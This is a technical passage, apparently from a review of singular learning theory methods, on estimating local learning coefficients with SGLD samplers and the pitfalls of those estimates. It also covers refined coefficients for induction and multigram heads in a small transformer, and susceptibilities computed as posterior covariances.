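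The choice of $\beta$ affects the estimate in practice, although in theory the factor $n\beta$ in the estimator compensates for it. Even a modest change can confound a comparison. Wang and colleagues suspect that raising $n\beta$ from 23 to 30 shifted some of the stage boundaries they observed. The localization strength $\gamma$ also affects the estimate. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* varied only the sampler settings for one trained model and found a log-linear relationship between $\gamma$ and the estimated LLC at each step size. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports the variance $1/\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$, and Cai reports the radius $1/\sqrt\gamma$.

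Batch size matters because noise in the gradient adds to the noise that the sampler injects. If the gradient for one weight has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between batches, the variance added at each step grows by a fraction $\epsilon(n\beta)^2\sigma^2/4$. At Wang and colleagues' settings, this is 22% for $\sigma=1$. A smaller batch therefore makes the perturbations larger and the recorded losses noisier.

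### Signs of failure

Divergence is the easiest failure to spot. The loss spikes, the computation returns invalid numbers, or the estimate exceeds half the number of weights in the component, which is the highest possible LLC. That limit catches only large errors. For example, a head made of four 256-by-32 matrices has about 33,000 weights, so any estimate below about 16,400 would pass.

A negative LLC estimate usually means that the guiding loss decreases in some direction from $w^*$, as the previous section explained, or that the chain has moved to a region of lower loss. More draws will not fix either problem.

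Noise in a plot makes drift harder to spot. An investigator can compare a chain's average loss over its third quarter with its average over the last quarter, then double the chain's length. If the estimate keeps rising or falling, the chain has not settled and its average depends on how long it ran.

Successive draws are also correlated. In a shallow direction with $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=200$, the squared displacements at neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.81, so 200 draws have an effective sample size of about 21, meaning they contain about as much information as 21 independent draws. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* recommends reporting the effective sample size rather than discarding many intermediate draws. The paper also gives typical ranges of 4 to 8 chains, 200 to 1,000 draws per chain and 100 to 500 discarded early steps.

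If the chains' estimates differ by as much as the gap between two heads, the data do not support ranking those heads. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the chains start at $w^*$, and four chains that have barely moved will agree closely.

### Testing samplers where the answer is known

*From Global to Local* compares samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices with no non-linearity between them. Many sets of matrices have the same product, so the best weights are highly degenerate. Lau and colleagues' test on such networks used the lowest coefficient among all optimal weights, which is only a lower bound on the coefficient of a particular set. *From Global to Local* instead constructs weights whose own coefficient is known.

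Some of these weight settings are the most degenerate possible, and a formula gives their coefficient for networks with up to about 100 million weights. Less degenerate settings require solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limits the calculation to networks with up to about 10,000 weights.

The benchmark covers plain SGLD, two samplers with momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT) and two that adapt the step size to each weight (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD). RMSPropSGLD keeps a running average $v$ of each weight's squared gradient $g^2$ and uses it to set that weight's step size:

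$$v\leftarrow b\,v+(1-b)\,g^2,\qquad \epsilon_{\text{weight}}=\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt v+a}.$$

Here $b$ sets how slowly the average changes and $a$ prevents division by zero. This rescaling, called preconditioning, applies to both the gradient and the noise. It gives weights with small gradients larger steps, whereas plain SGLD must use one step size small enough for the steepest direction. The step sizes listed for the two samplers are therefore not comparable. For example, a base step of 0.00001 becomes 0.01 for a weight whose typical gradient is 0.001.

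On networks with about 10 million weights, the two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the others, and their estimates varied less. Plain SGLD reached an average error of zero only at step sizes where many of its runs failed. The adaptive samplers' advantage was smaller at 100 million weights and less clear at 100,000. On networks with about 10,000 weights, SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall.

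Another advantage of RMSPropSGLD is that its failures are easy to notice. Above a certain step size its estimates explode, whereas those of AdamSGLD get worse gradually. In the benchmark's one test on a language model, using a head in a four-layer transformer, RMSPropSGLD gave similar LLC curves over training at different step sizes, and plain SGLD did not. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found RMSPropSGLD better than plain SGLD on a deep linear network, and insensitive to $a$ and $b$ within a certain range. RMSPropSGLD is the sensible default for larger models, and Gordon and colleagues used it for every Pythia model they studied.

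However, the benchmark's settings were far from those used on language models. Its chains ran for 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90%, with $\gamma=1$ and $n\beta$ of about 72,000. With these settings the localization penalty has almost no effect, while at $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$ it dominates every direction with curvature below 6.7. Accuracy in the benchmark therefore does not carry over to estimates made with the settings in the table. No theorem guarantees convergence either, because existing proofs assume that gradients grow slowly away from the minimum, which is false even for deep linear networks with two or more layers.

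### How far to trust a ranking

When two heads are measured with identical settings, many errors shift both estimates in the same direction, so there is good reason to trust their order more than their values. *From Global to Local* supports this with a test of how often samplers put two true coefficients in the right order, in which the adaptive samplers did well even at step sizes too small to give accurate values.

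The sampler errors it found also tend to preserve the order of the coefficients, because they widen the gap between low and high ones. Plain SGLD underestimated the lowest coefficients, which belong to the most degenerate weights, and was accurate for less degenerate weights. RMSPropSGLD mainly overestimated the higher coefficients.

Most of these comparisons were easy, though, and comparing two similar heads would be harder. The networks in the 10-million class had 2 to 20 layers and widths from 500 to 2,000, so many pairs must have had very different coefficients.

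The localization penalty can even reverse a ranking. Suppose that head A has 10 directions with curvature 20, head B has 30 directions with curvature 1, and all their other directions are flat. Their true LLCs are 5 and 15. With $n\beta=30$, exact sampling would give these estimates:

| $\gamma$ | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.75 | 1.96 |
| 20 | 4.84 | 9.00 |

The ranking at $\gamma=200$ is wrong, and neither more chains nor a better sampler would correct it. Measuring at several values of $\gamma$ would reveal the error, although lower values need longer chains. A ranking that stays the same across a tenfold change in $\gamma$ is much more trustworthy than one measured at a single value.

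Comparisons between models trained with different settings also need one fixed loss function, as in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, because otherwise the estimates would describe different landscapes.

### Removing minibatch noise

The usual LLC estimate is an average of losses, so random differences between evaluation batches make it less precise but do not bias it. The loss at $w^*$ needs to be measured accurately, because an error of 0.01 shifts the estimate by 0.3 when $n\beta=30$. If every head uses the same value for this loss, the error does not change the differences between their estimates.

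Batch noise does more harm to an alternative estimate that Toru Imai proposed in 2019:

$$\hat\lambda_{\text{var}}=(n\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[L_n(w)\big].$$

The assumptions under which the loss above the minimum has mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$ also imply that its variance is $\lambda/(n\beta)^2$, so $\lambda$ can be estimated from either. Using the variance doesn't require a baseline, which is attractive for checkpoints in the middle of training. But noise between batches adds to the variance, and the formula multiplies this extra variance by $(n\beta)^2$.

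Cai removes this noise by evaluating every sampled set of weights on $N$ fresh batches. Let $\bar L_m$ be the average of the $N$ losses at draw $m$, $s_m^2$ their variance, and $M$ the number of draws. The corrected estimate is

$$(n\beta)^2\left[\mathrm{Var}(\bar L_m)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{s_m^2}{N}\right].$$

On the loss $u^2$, with $n\beta=10{,}000$ and 64 evaluations per draw, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.002 added 6.25 to the estimate. Correcting for the noise reduced the estimate from 6.83 to 0.576, close to the target of 0.554 at that step size.

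Cai then trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits and measured each one during training. The averages were as follows:

| Epoch | Uncorrected variance estimate | Corrected | Share due to batch noise | Usual estimate from the mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,083.6 | 1,385.0 | 55.1% | −3,161.1 |
| 40 | 800.9 | 179.8 | 77.5% | 252.7 |
| 100 | 558.8 | 228.1 | 59.2% | 373.4 |

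In all five networks, the uncorrected estimate fell between epochs 40 and 100 while the corrected one rose. The corrected estimate fell early and rose late in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localization radius. At the largest radius, however, the uncorrected estimate also rose late, so whether the two move in opposite directions depends on $\gamma$.

The usual estimate also rose after epoch 40, so batch noise would not have misled someone using that estimate. Its large negative value at epoch 1 shows that the weights were not yet near a minimum. The variance estimate does not reveal this, because a slope makes it larger and positive. The correction also does not remove errors in the sampling itself, including those from the step size.

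Susceptibilities are covariances, so they can have a similar problem. In Baker and colleagues' estimator, the training loss appears in both quantities in the covariance. If it is computed on the same batch both times, the shared noise does not average out. Using separate batches would prevent this.

### Computing cost

Baker and colleagues' formula for running time from the previous section, $mC(T+kF)$ for $m$ components and $C$ draws, assumes one sampling step per draw. With $s$ steps between draws, the running time becomes $mC(sT+kF)$. A training step ($T$) takes roughly as long as evaluating the model three times ($3F$), so with 13 probe datasets ($k=13$) and $s=1$, about four fifths of the time is spent evaluating the probes. Taking several steps between draws therefore makes each evaluation more informative while adding relatively little time.

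Measuring all 384 heads of Pythia-410M at one checkpoint cost about \$2,000, compared with \$5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. Measuring a series of checkpoints, spaced more widely as training goes on, typically costs about as much as training the model. The dataset measurements for 29 checkpoints of the 3-million-weight model took about 20 hours on ten A100 GPUs.

Longer chains take more compute. Gordon and colleagues used up to 40 H200 GPUs at once for as long as five days per model, or at most 4,800 GPU-hours. A single LLC estimate takes much less. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* used about 3.5 hours on one H200 for the whole of Pythia-6.9B, although with the very short chains described above.

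### What a report should state

Readers can judge an estimate only if the report gives:

- the checkpoint, the component, and the data that guided the sampler and supplied the scores;
- the sampler, including any preconditioning constants, with the step size, $n\beta$, $\gamma$ and batch size;
- the number of chains, draws, steps between draws and discarded early steps;
- how the investigators chose these settings, and whether they used the same ones for every component;
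- the loss along the chains, and the number of failed or excluded chains with the rule for excluding them;
- the result from each chain and the effective sample size;
- the batches behind the baseline loss, and the size of the guiding loss's gradient at $w^*$;
- results at other step sizes and values of $\gamma$, including any change in the ranking.

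## Measuring how much a component matters for code

The comparison of induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 on code comes from Wang and colleagues, who introduced refined learning coefficients in a paper released in October 2024 and presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They wanted to know which parts of a model develop in response to which patterns in the data, and code was their main test case.

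### The refined coefficient

The refined coefficient changes the ordinary LLC in two ways. Only one component's weights may vary, and the loss comes from a chosen probe distribution. Let $v$ stand for the weights of a component $C$ and $u$ for all the other weights, so that $w^*=(u^*,v^*)$. Let $L'$ be the population loss on the probe distribution $q'$, and let $B$ be a neighbourhood of $v^*$ in which $L'(u^*,v)$ never falls below $L'(u^*,v^*)$. The volume of nearly-as-good settings of the component is

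$$V(t)=\int_{v\in B,\;\;L'(u^*,v)-L'(u^*,v^*)<t}dv,$$

and the weight- and data-refined LLC, $\lambda(w^*;C,q')$, follows from $V(t)$ by the same limit as the ordinary LLC.

This quantity is called the weight-refined LLC when $q'$ is the training distribution, and the data-refined LLC when $C$ is the whole network. A head's LLC on code uses both refinements.

The estimate uses the usual procedure, with SGLD varying only $v$ and with batches from $q'$ for both the updates and the losses.

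The heads' values do not add up to the value for the whole model. Suppose the loss depends on two weights only through the square of their sum. Each weight on its own has a coefficient of $\tfrac12$, because the other is held fixed and cannot compensate. The pair also has a coefficient of $\tfrac12$, rather than 1.

### The model and its heads

The model has two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers, the blocks of artificial neurons that hold many of the weights in an ordinary transformer. It represents each token as a vector of 256 numbers. The label 1:6 means head 6 of layer 1. Both counts start at zero, so layer 1 is the upper layer. Training ran for about 50,000 steps on batches of 100 texts from a filtered subset of the Pile, or roughly 5 billion tokens in total.

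Wang and colleagues sorted the sixteen heads by behaviour. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 attend mainly to the previous token, head 0:5 attends to the current token, and heads 1:6 and 1:7 are the induction heads. They called the other eleven heads multigram heads because deleting one mainly harms the prediction of multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent. Head 1:4, for example, helps complete "prevent ... from" and "Associated Press", while head 1:5 closes brackets and quotation marks.

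A model this small is not useful for programming, but other methods had already identified its induction heads, so the new measurement could be compared with those results.

### Predictions and result

Code often repeats variable names and bits of syntax, so an induction head should score higher on code than on the training text. Many multigrams common in news and other prose are rare in code, so a head that specializes in them should score lower on code. These predictions don't specify how large either difference should be.

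Both held when Wang and colleagues measured the heads on GitHub code. Perturbing the multigram heads of layer 1 raised the loss on code much less than perturbing the induction heads did. Of the two induction heads, perturbing 1:6 raised the loss much more than perturbing 1:7.

This comparison is better than most because 1:6 and 1:7 have matching values on the training data. If their weights were just on different scales, their values should have differed on both datasets, unless something else cancelled the effect on the training text. The code loss could still slope more steeply in the weights of 1:7, which would lower the estimate for 1:7 on code, and the gradient check would reveal this.

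The rise in the induction heads' values is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe the refined coefficient as the information a head holds about the patterns in one part of the data. But if code is part of the training mixture, a head cannot hold more information about the patterns in code than about all the patterns in the mixture.

The definition leads to the same conclusion. Suppose code makes up a share $p$ of the training data, and $w^*$ is a local minimum of both the loss on code and the loss on everything else. Any nearby change that raises the training loss by less than $t$ must then raise the code loss by less than $t/p$. As $t$ shrinks, the volume of weights that keep the training loss low therefore shrinks at least as fast as the volume that keep the code loss low, so the true coefficient on code can be no higher than the coefficient on the whole mixture. The GitHub sample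 closely resembled a slice of the training data, though it was not one.

So the rise probably reflects the estimator's sensitivity to curvature at $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$. As a constructed example, take a weight that affects only the prediction of repeated punctuation, where the loss has curvature 100. If repeated punctuation makes up 5% of predictions in the training data and 20% in code, the average losses have curvatures of 5 and 20. The true coefficient is 0.5 on both datasets. The estimates are

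$$\frac12\cdot\frac{30\times5}{30\times5+200}\approx0.214\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac12\cdot\frac{30\times20}{30\times20+200}=0.375.$$

The estimate is higher on code because the weight is used more often there. This fits the more modest interpretation that Wang and colleagues also give, that disturbing the head does more damage to predictions of code. But it is weak evidence that the head stores more detail about code.

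### Checking the difference by ablation

Based on the gap on code, Wang and colleagues predicted that 1:6 specializes in the kinds of repetition that are common in code. To check this without using learning coefficients, they used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over the dataset. They then searched 100,000 samples of training data for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. If each sample was a full text of 1,024 tokens, they selected about one token in 100,000.

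Automatic rules then sorted these tokens by pattern, testing first for induction, then for matching brackets, then for multigrams with gaps, and finally for multigrams without gaps. A token counted as induction if it completed a sequence that had occurred earlier in the text and the induction head attended most strongly to the earlier copy of that token.

The examples for 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters than those for 1:7, as the prediction implied. The rules recognised almost the same share as induction for both heads, 48.1% each in the conference version by Wang and colleagues. In that version, the rules left 44.9% of the tokens for 1:6 and 47.3% of those for 1:7 unexplained until someone inspected them by hand. The two heads therefore seem to do similar amounts of induction, but on different kinds of repeated text.

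This check has the advantage of not depending on the sampler, but it is informal. The researchers judged the "syntactic or structural flavor" of the contexts from examples, and they knew which head each example belonged to. It would be more convincing to count the punctuation marks in the two sets of 1,000 tokens, or to have someone sort the contexts without knowing which head they belonged to.

The selection also favours extreme cases. A head could have its largest effects on a few odd strings of symbols even if most of its total effect is on ordinary words. Because the tokens came from the general training data, the check shows what kinds of token depend on each head but does not compare how much total damage removing each head does to code. That comparison would require ablating each head in turn and measuring the average rise in loss on code and on prose.

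### When the two heads formed

Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement at checkpoints throughout training. On code, the value for head 1:7 rose and peaked several thousand steps before the value for head 1:6. If the value peaks when a head has largely taken on its role, head 1:7 formed first.

They compared these curves with the in-context learning score, which is the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th. A model that makes good use of earlier text predicts the 500th token better, so the score falls as induction develops. Deleting 1:7 leaves 1:6 as the only induction head, so any remaining fall in the score should come mostly from 1:6. This fall coincided with the peak in the code curve for 1:6. Deleting 1:6 gave the corresponding result for 1:7. When the sampler could vary both heads' weights at once, the code curve peaked when the intact model's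 score stopped falling.

This is good evidence that the code measurement tracks the development of induction, since the score involves neither code nor perturbed weights. It also confirms that the two heads developed differently. It is only weak evidence on whether 1:6 specializes in code, because the score measures general use of context.

The heads may also differ because of the order in which they formed. If 1:7 already handled repeated words and names by the time 1:6 developed, the largest remaining gains for 1:6 may have been in repeated punctuation. The division of labour would then depend on which head happened to form first. Nobody has tested this explanation. Two of the four training runs that Wang and colleagues examined produced only one induction head, so this kind of model does not always develop the split.

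### Other datasets

Code was one of several probe distributions. For the whole model, Wang and colleagues also followed the data-refined LLC through training on these datasets:

- general collections, namely the Pile, TinyStories and Wikitext (a set of Wikipedia articles);
- abstracts of scientific preprints in mathematics, physics, computer science and economics;
- several human languages, all written in the Latin alphabet because the model's small vocabulary handles other scripts badly;
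- several programming languages, drawn from GitHub.

Most of the curves looked like the original LLC curve, shifted up or down. The curves for programming languages were the exception, and code in general showed the development of induction more strongly. A shared shape would be expected if the main stages of training changed how the model handles every kind of text. It also means that most of these probes added little to what the training data had already shown.

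Mathematics had the highest curve among the sciences, followed by computer science, physics and economics. Wang and colleagues write that this order did not surprise them, but they had not predicted it. A curve's height depends on how much detail the model holds about the field, but also on the curvature of the field's loss and on how far $w^*$ is from a minimum of that loss. The order is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned more about mathematics than about economics.

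Some of the curves also changed shape. The original LLC falls in the middle of training, from 6,500 to 8,500 steps. For the scientific fields, this fall was deeper and lasted longer. For TinyStories, the human languages and the programming languages, the fall flattened out. For the remaining datasets, it came slightly earlier, from 5,500 to 8,000 steps.

Wang and colleagues mainly blame the change in $n\beta$ from 23 to 30 between the original measurement and these. In the one-weight formula, with $\gamma$ held at 200, this change raises the estimate by about 26% for a weight with curvature 1 but by only 8% for a weight with curvature 20. The model's curvatures change during training, so the new setting can raise some parts of the curve more than others and move its peaks and troughs.

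That explanation works for a difference between the old curve and a new one, but less well for differences among the new curves, which share the same setting. If the fall flattened out for TinyStories but not for Wikitext, either the data caused the difference or the two datasets responded differently to the change in $n\beta$. Measuring every dataset at both settings would distinguish these possibilities. The confound does not affect the comparison between heads 1:6 and 1:7, because both had the same settings.

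### Code or repeated syntax?

Published descriptions of head 1:6 differ in how strongly they link it to code. Wang and colleagues label it "Induction (Code)" in a table of heads, but "Punctuation/symbols" in a diagram, where 1:7 is "Natural language". In the text, they say 1:6 appears "partly specialized to code". Jesse Hoogland, one of the paper's lead authors, told Filan (2024) in the podcast episode *38.2* that one induction head seemed more important for code and that further analysis pointed to syntax and punctuation.

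These labels could mean that 1:6 specializes in code as a kind of text, or, more narrowly, that it helps to predict repeated punctuation and syntax wherever they occur, which are more common in code. The value would be higher on GitHub data in either case, so the main experiment cannot distinguish the two. In the constructed example above, the weight had exactly the same effect on repeated punctuation in code and in prose, but its estimate was still higher on code.

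The claims make different predictions when the type of text and the type of repetition vary separately:

| Repeated material | If 1:6 specializes in code | If 1:6 specializes in repeated syntax |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets and operators in code | Large effect | Large effect |
| Variable names in code | Large effect | Small effect |
| Punctuation in tables or citation lists | Small effect | Large effect |
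| People's names in news stories | Small effect | Small effect |

The middle two rows would distinguish between them. An investigator would need to match the four groups for how often the sequences repeat, how far apart the copies are and how hard the tokens are to predict, since any of these could also affect the result.

The existing evidence favours the narrower claim. The ablation examples came from the general training data, and punctuation distinguished those for 1:6. Later work on the same model also points towards repetition. Baker and colleagues measured how each head responded to individual tokens and looked for the main contrasts in the results. One contrast separated repeated sequences from word endings and grouped 1:6 and 1:7 with the previous-token and current-token heads that support induction. The same grouping appeared in all four models they trained from different random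 starting points. Both induction heads fall on the same side of this contrast, so it supports the link between induction heads and repetition but does not explain how 1:6 differs from 1:7.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that code "may have" significantly influenced head 1:6, but a measurement on finished weights cannot establish what caused the head to specialize. Code could have provided most of the repeated punctuation that shaped it, but so could markup, reference lists or tables. A direct test would be to train a similar model without code and check whether a head like 1:6 still forms. A single pair of models would not be enough, because training runs vary.

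### Using a smaller model as the probe

A probe distribution can also come from another model. Wang and colleagues used such a distribution to study when each attention head gained or lost information about simple multigrams.

The analysis relied on a known difference between small transformers with different numbers of attention layers. A model with no attention layers can predict only from the current token, so it learns common pairs of tokens. A model with one attention layer can also learn simple multigrams, such as a word that becomes likely because another word appeared some distance back. More complex patterns may need heads in different layers to work together. During training, the two-layer model first behaves much like a model with no attention layers, then much like a one-layer model. It starts to behave differently from the one-layer model in the third of its five training stages.

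Wang and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer model $M$ and used its predictions as the target:

$$L_n(w;M)=\frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{i\le n}\;\sum_{k<K}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(M(t^i_1,\dots,t^i_k)\;\Big\|\;f_w(t^i_1,\dots,t^i_k)\Big).$$

Here $f_w$ gives the two-layer model's next-token probabilities, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Comparing all the probabilities at once avoids generating text with the one-layer model and removes the noise from drawing a single next token each time.

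Early in training, the heads had similar values on the one-layer probe and on the ordinary training data. Around the third stage, the values on the probe started to fall relative to those on the training data. The induction, previous-token and current-token heads were among those with the largest relative falls. These heads had helped to predict simple multigrams early on and later took up other roles, which explains the falls.

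Surprisingly, the multigram heads in layer 0 belonged to the same group. During the third stage, their values on the one-layer probe fell while those of the layer 1 multigram heads rose. Yet ablation indicated that the layer 0 heads helped predict multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads were losing some of their simple multigrams and starting to pass information to the heads above them.

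The values alone only weakly support that idea. Once the two-layer model predicts better than the one-layer model, $w^*$ is no longer a minimum of the divergence between them. The sampler can then reduce the divergence by moving the weights back towards simpler predictions, which lowers the estimate. A falling value could therefore mean that a head holds less information about simple multigrams, or only that the whole model has moved away from its one-layer counterpart. Checking the divergence's gradient at each checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations.

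### The multigram circuit

The better evidence comes from follow-up experiments that did not use learning coefficients. Wang and colleagues first compared the tokens that depended on each head at step 8,500 and at the end of training. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end, these words were no longer among the tokens most affected by ablating it. Ablation instead mainly harmed the model's ability to close brackets and quotation marks, which is also the speciality of head 1:5.

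Some multigrams moved between layers. At step 8,500, head 0:0 helped predict "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 had taken over, and 0:0 was involved only when "ago" completed a longer word, such as "Santiago".

To test whether the layers were working together, Wang and colleagues wrote synthetic sentences with brackets and used path patching, which isolates the influence of some heads on another:

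1. They ran the model with the outputs of the layer 0 multigram heads replaced by their averages, and saved the resulting output of head 1:5.
2. They ran the intact model on the same sentences, but substituted the saved output for the one that 1:5 would have produced.
3. They measured the loss on the closing token.

Since everything else in the second run was intact, any extra loss had to come from disrupting what the layer 0 heads normally supply to head 1:5. Loss rose for quotation marks nested inside brackets, starting at the point in training when the one-layer probe had suggested a change of role. For simple brackets, loss rose somewhat during the fourth stage but was only slightly higher by the end of training. Head 1:5 thus came to need the lower heads for the nested case but could close simple brackets largely without them.

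A calculation on the weights gave further support. The K-composition score measures how strongly the output of an earlier head $h_1$ can affect where a later head $h_2$ attends:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}.$$

The matrix $W_{OV}$ describes what a head writes, $W_{QK}$ describes how a head distributes its attention, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The scores between multigram heads in the two layers fell in the second stage and rose together in the fourth, while the scores between layer 0 multigram heads and the induction heads began to fall. Wang and colleagues call this coordination between the layers the multigram circuit.

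Path patching gives good evidence that the upper head depends on the lower ones when it closes nested brackets. The evidence for a general circuit is weaker. The experiment disabled all the layer 0 multigram heads at once, so it does not show which of them head 1:5 depends on, and it tested only one upper head, on artificial sentences. A high composition score shows only that one head's output is in a form that another can use, not what information passes between them.

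In the interview with Filan, Hoogland called the circuit "every bit as fundamental as the induction circuit", but said that the researchers did not yet fully understand the model. The evidence seems to support that caution better than it supports the comparison with the induction circuit. Extending the patching experiment to the other five multigram heads in layer 1, using natural text that contains the phrases each head predicts, would show whether the coordination goes beyond brackets.

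## Measuring the response to a small shift towards a dataset

Baker and colleagues proposed susceptibilities in April 2025 and presented them at ICLR 2026. A susceptibility to code measures how an average over the local posterior would change if the training data contained slightly more code. Susceptibilities use training-guided sampling, so the sampler never follows the loss on code. The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material magnetizes in a weak magnetic field.

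### Why a covariance predicts the response

Let $L$ be the loss on the training distribution and $L'$ the loss on a probe distribution. If a fraction $h$ of the training data came from the probe, the loss would be

$$L^h=(1-h)L+hL'=L+h\,\Delta L,\qquad \Delta L=L'-L.$$

An observable $\phi$ is any quantity computed from the weights, such as a loss. Write $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ for its average over the local posterior that belongs to $L^h$, and $\langle\phi\rangle$ for the average when $h=0$. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes, divided by $n\beta$:

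$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}.$$

Shifting the data multiplies the posterior probability of each weight setting by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L(w)}$, apart from normalization. The new average is therefore a ratio of averages over the old posterior. To first order in $h$,

$$\langle\phi\rangle_h=\frac{\langle\phi\,e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}\rangle}{\langle e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}\rangle}\approx\langle\phi\rangle-n\beta h\big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle-\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big).$$

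Dividing the change by $n\beta h$ gives

$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L).$$

Everything on the right comes from the posterior for the original data, so there is no need to retrain the model or sample from the shifted posterior. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes the samples as a cloud of points. The shift moves probability from points where $\Delta L$ is above average to points where it is below average. The average of $\phi$ changes only if $\phi$ tends to differ between the two groups.

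The formula predicts how the local posterior around one set of trained weights changes. A model trained from scratch on the shifted data could end up in a different region of weight space. The prediction is also linear, so it is accurate only when $n\beta h$ times the spread of $\Delta L$ across the samples is well below 1.

The definition uses population losses, while the estimate uses losses on sampled text. Wang, Donoway and Murfet report that Elliott and Murfet proved in 2026 that the estimate converges to the population value as $n\beta$ grows without limit and $\beta$ shrinks to zero. The theorem applies to exact samples from the posterior, so it does not cover the errors of SGLD. It also gives no error bound at $n\beta=30$.

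### The one-weight example again

Take the single weight from earlier, with training curvature 20, $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, so that its displacement $x$ has variance $1/800$. Let the observable be the rise in training loss, $10x^2$. If the probe loss has curvature 40 and slope $s$, then $\Delta L$ is $sx+10x^2$ plus a constant, and

$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(10x^2,\;sx+10x^2\big)=-\frac{200}{800^2}\approx-0.0003.$$

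The slope has dropped out, because $x$ does not covary with $x^2$.

Sampling the shifted posterior directly gives nearly the same answer. With no slope, the average rise in training loss is $10/(800+600h)$, which falls from 0.0125 at $h=0$ to 0.0116 at $h=0.1$. Dividing the change by $n\beta h=3$ gives $-0.00029$. The response is negative because a larger share of probe data would keep the weight closer to its trained value.

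A probe loss with the same curvature as the training loss has a susceptibility of zero, and one that does not depend on the weight has a susceptibility of $+0.0003$. A susceptibility of zero therefore means that the probe constrains the weight about as much as the training data do, although it is easily misread as meaning that the probe loss does not depend on the weight.

The slope causes two lesser problems. First, it adds noise. With $s=1$, it takes about 20 independent draws to average the slope's contribution down to the size of the response. Second, the slope contributes again at second order in $h$. If $s=3$, a real shift of 10% would move the weight far enough from its trained value to raise the average training loss slightly, even though the susceptibility is negative.

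### The observable for one component

With $u$ again standing for the weights outside the component, Baker and colleagues use

$$\phi_C(w)=\delta(u-u^*)\,\big[L(w)-L(w^*)\big].$$

The delta function $\delta(u-u^*)$ restricts the average to weight settings in which all weights outside the component keep their trained values. The observable is therefore the rise in training loss when only the component's weights change.

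This restriction is the reason the estimator needs two sets of samples. Let $w_t$ be $r$ draws with only the component free, and $w'_t$ be $r$ draws with all the weights free. Then

$$\hat\chi=-\frac1r\sum_t\phi(w_t)\,\Delta L(w_t)+\Big[\frac1r\sum_t\phi(w_t)\Big]\Big[\frac1r\sum_t\Delta L(w'_t)\Big],$$

with $\phi(w_t)=L(w_t)-L(w^*)$ and batch averages in place of the population losses. The covariance contains three averages. Two of them include the observable, and so they run over the component-only draws. The third is the plain average of $\Delta L$, which has no delta function in it and runs over the full posterior. One set of full draws serves every component, so sixteen heads take seventeen sets.

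The full draws have a side effect that can outweigh the component's own response. Rearranging the estimator, with a subscript for the kind of draw, gives

$$\hat\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}_C(\phi,\Delta L)+\langle\phi\rangle_C\big(\langle\Delta L\rangle_{\text{full}}-\langle\Delta L\rangle_C\big).$$

Suppose a model has $N$ weights like the one above, each with training curvature 20 and probe curvature 40, and the component contains just one of them. The estimate is then about $-0.00047+0.00016N$, which is $-0.0003$ for $N=1$, zero for $N=3$ and positive for larger $N$. It rises with $N$, even though the component's own weight is the same, because a shift towards this probe keeps the other weights closer to their trained values. This makes the settings selected by the delta function more probable and so raises the average of the observable.

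So the second part, though included in the definition, carries little information about how the component uses the probe data. Its first factor is the component's weight-refined LLC estimate divided by $n\beta$. Its second factor will be similar for all heads if moving one head changes $\Delta L$ far less than moving the whole network. Heads with high refined LLCs would then have large responses of the same sign on the same dataset. Reporting the two parts separately requires no extra draws, since the component-only draws are enough to compute the first part.

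The estimator also omits the posterior density of the rest of the network at its trained values, which the delta function strictly requires as a factor. This factor differs between components, but it is positive, so omitting it can't change the sign of an estimate.

### What differed between heads

Baker and colleagues applied this to the two-layer model with sixteen heads from the previous section. Their probe distributions were 13 subsets of the Pile, each with 100,000 rows:

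- code from GitHub, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and discussions from Hacker News;
- scientific preprints, PubMed abstracts, full PubMed Central articles and NIH grant applications;
- court opinions, patent backgrounds and Enron emails;
- Wikipedia, a general web crawl and generated mathematics problems.

They also included the CodeParrot sample of GitHub files that Wang and colleagues had used to measure the refined LLC. They estimated the susceptibility of each head and of the whole network at 29 checkpoints from step 0 to step 49,900, spaced more closely early in training.

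For each probe, the team replaced $\Delta L$ with the loss on a mixture containing 10% probe text, minus the training loss. The loss on a mixture is the weighted average of the separate losses, so this only multiplies the expected susceptibility by 0.1 and does not reduce the probe's slope relative to its curvature. The estimate is noisier, however, because only about six of the 64 texts in a batch come from the probe. Evaluating pure probe text and dividing by ten would give the same expected value. As a check, the team averaged separate measurements for individual tokens, which should be ten times larger. The fitted ratio was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96.

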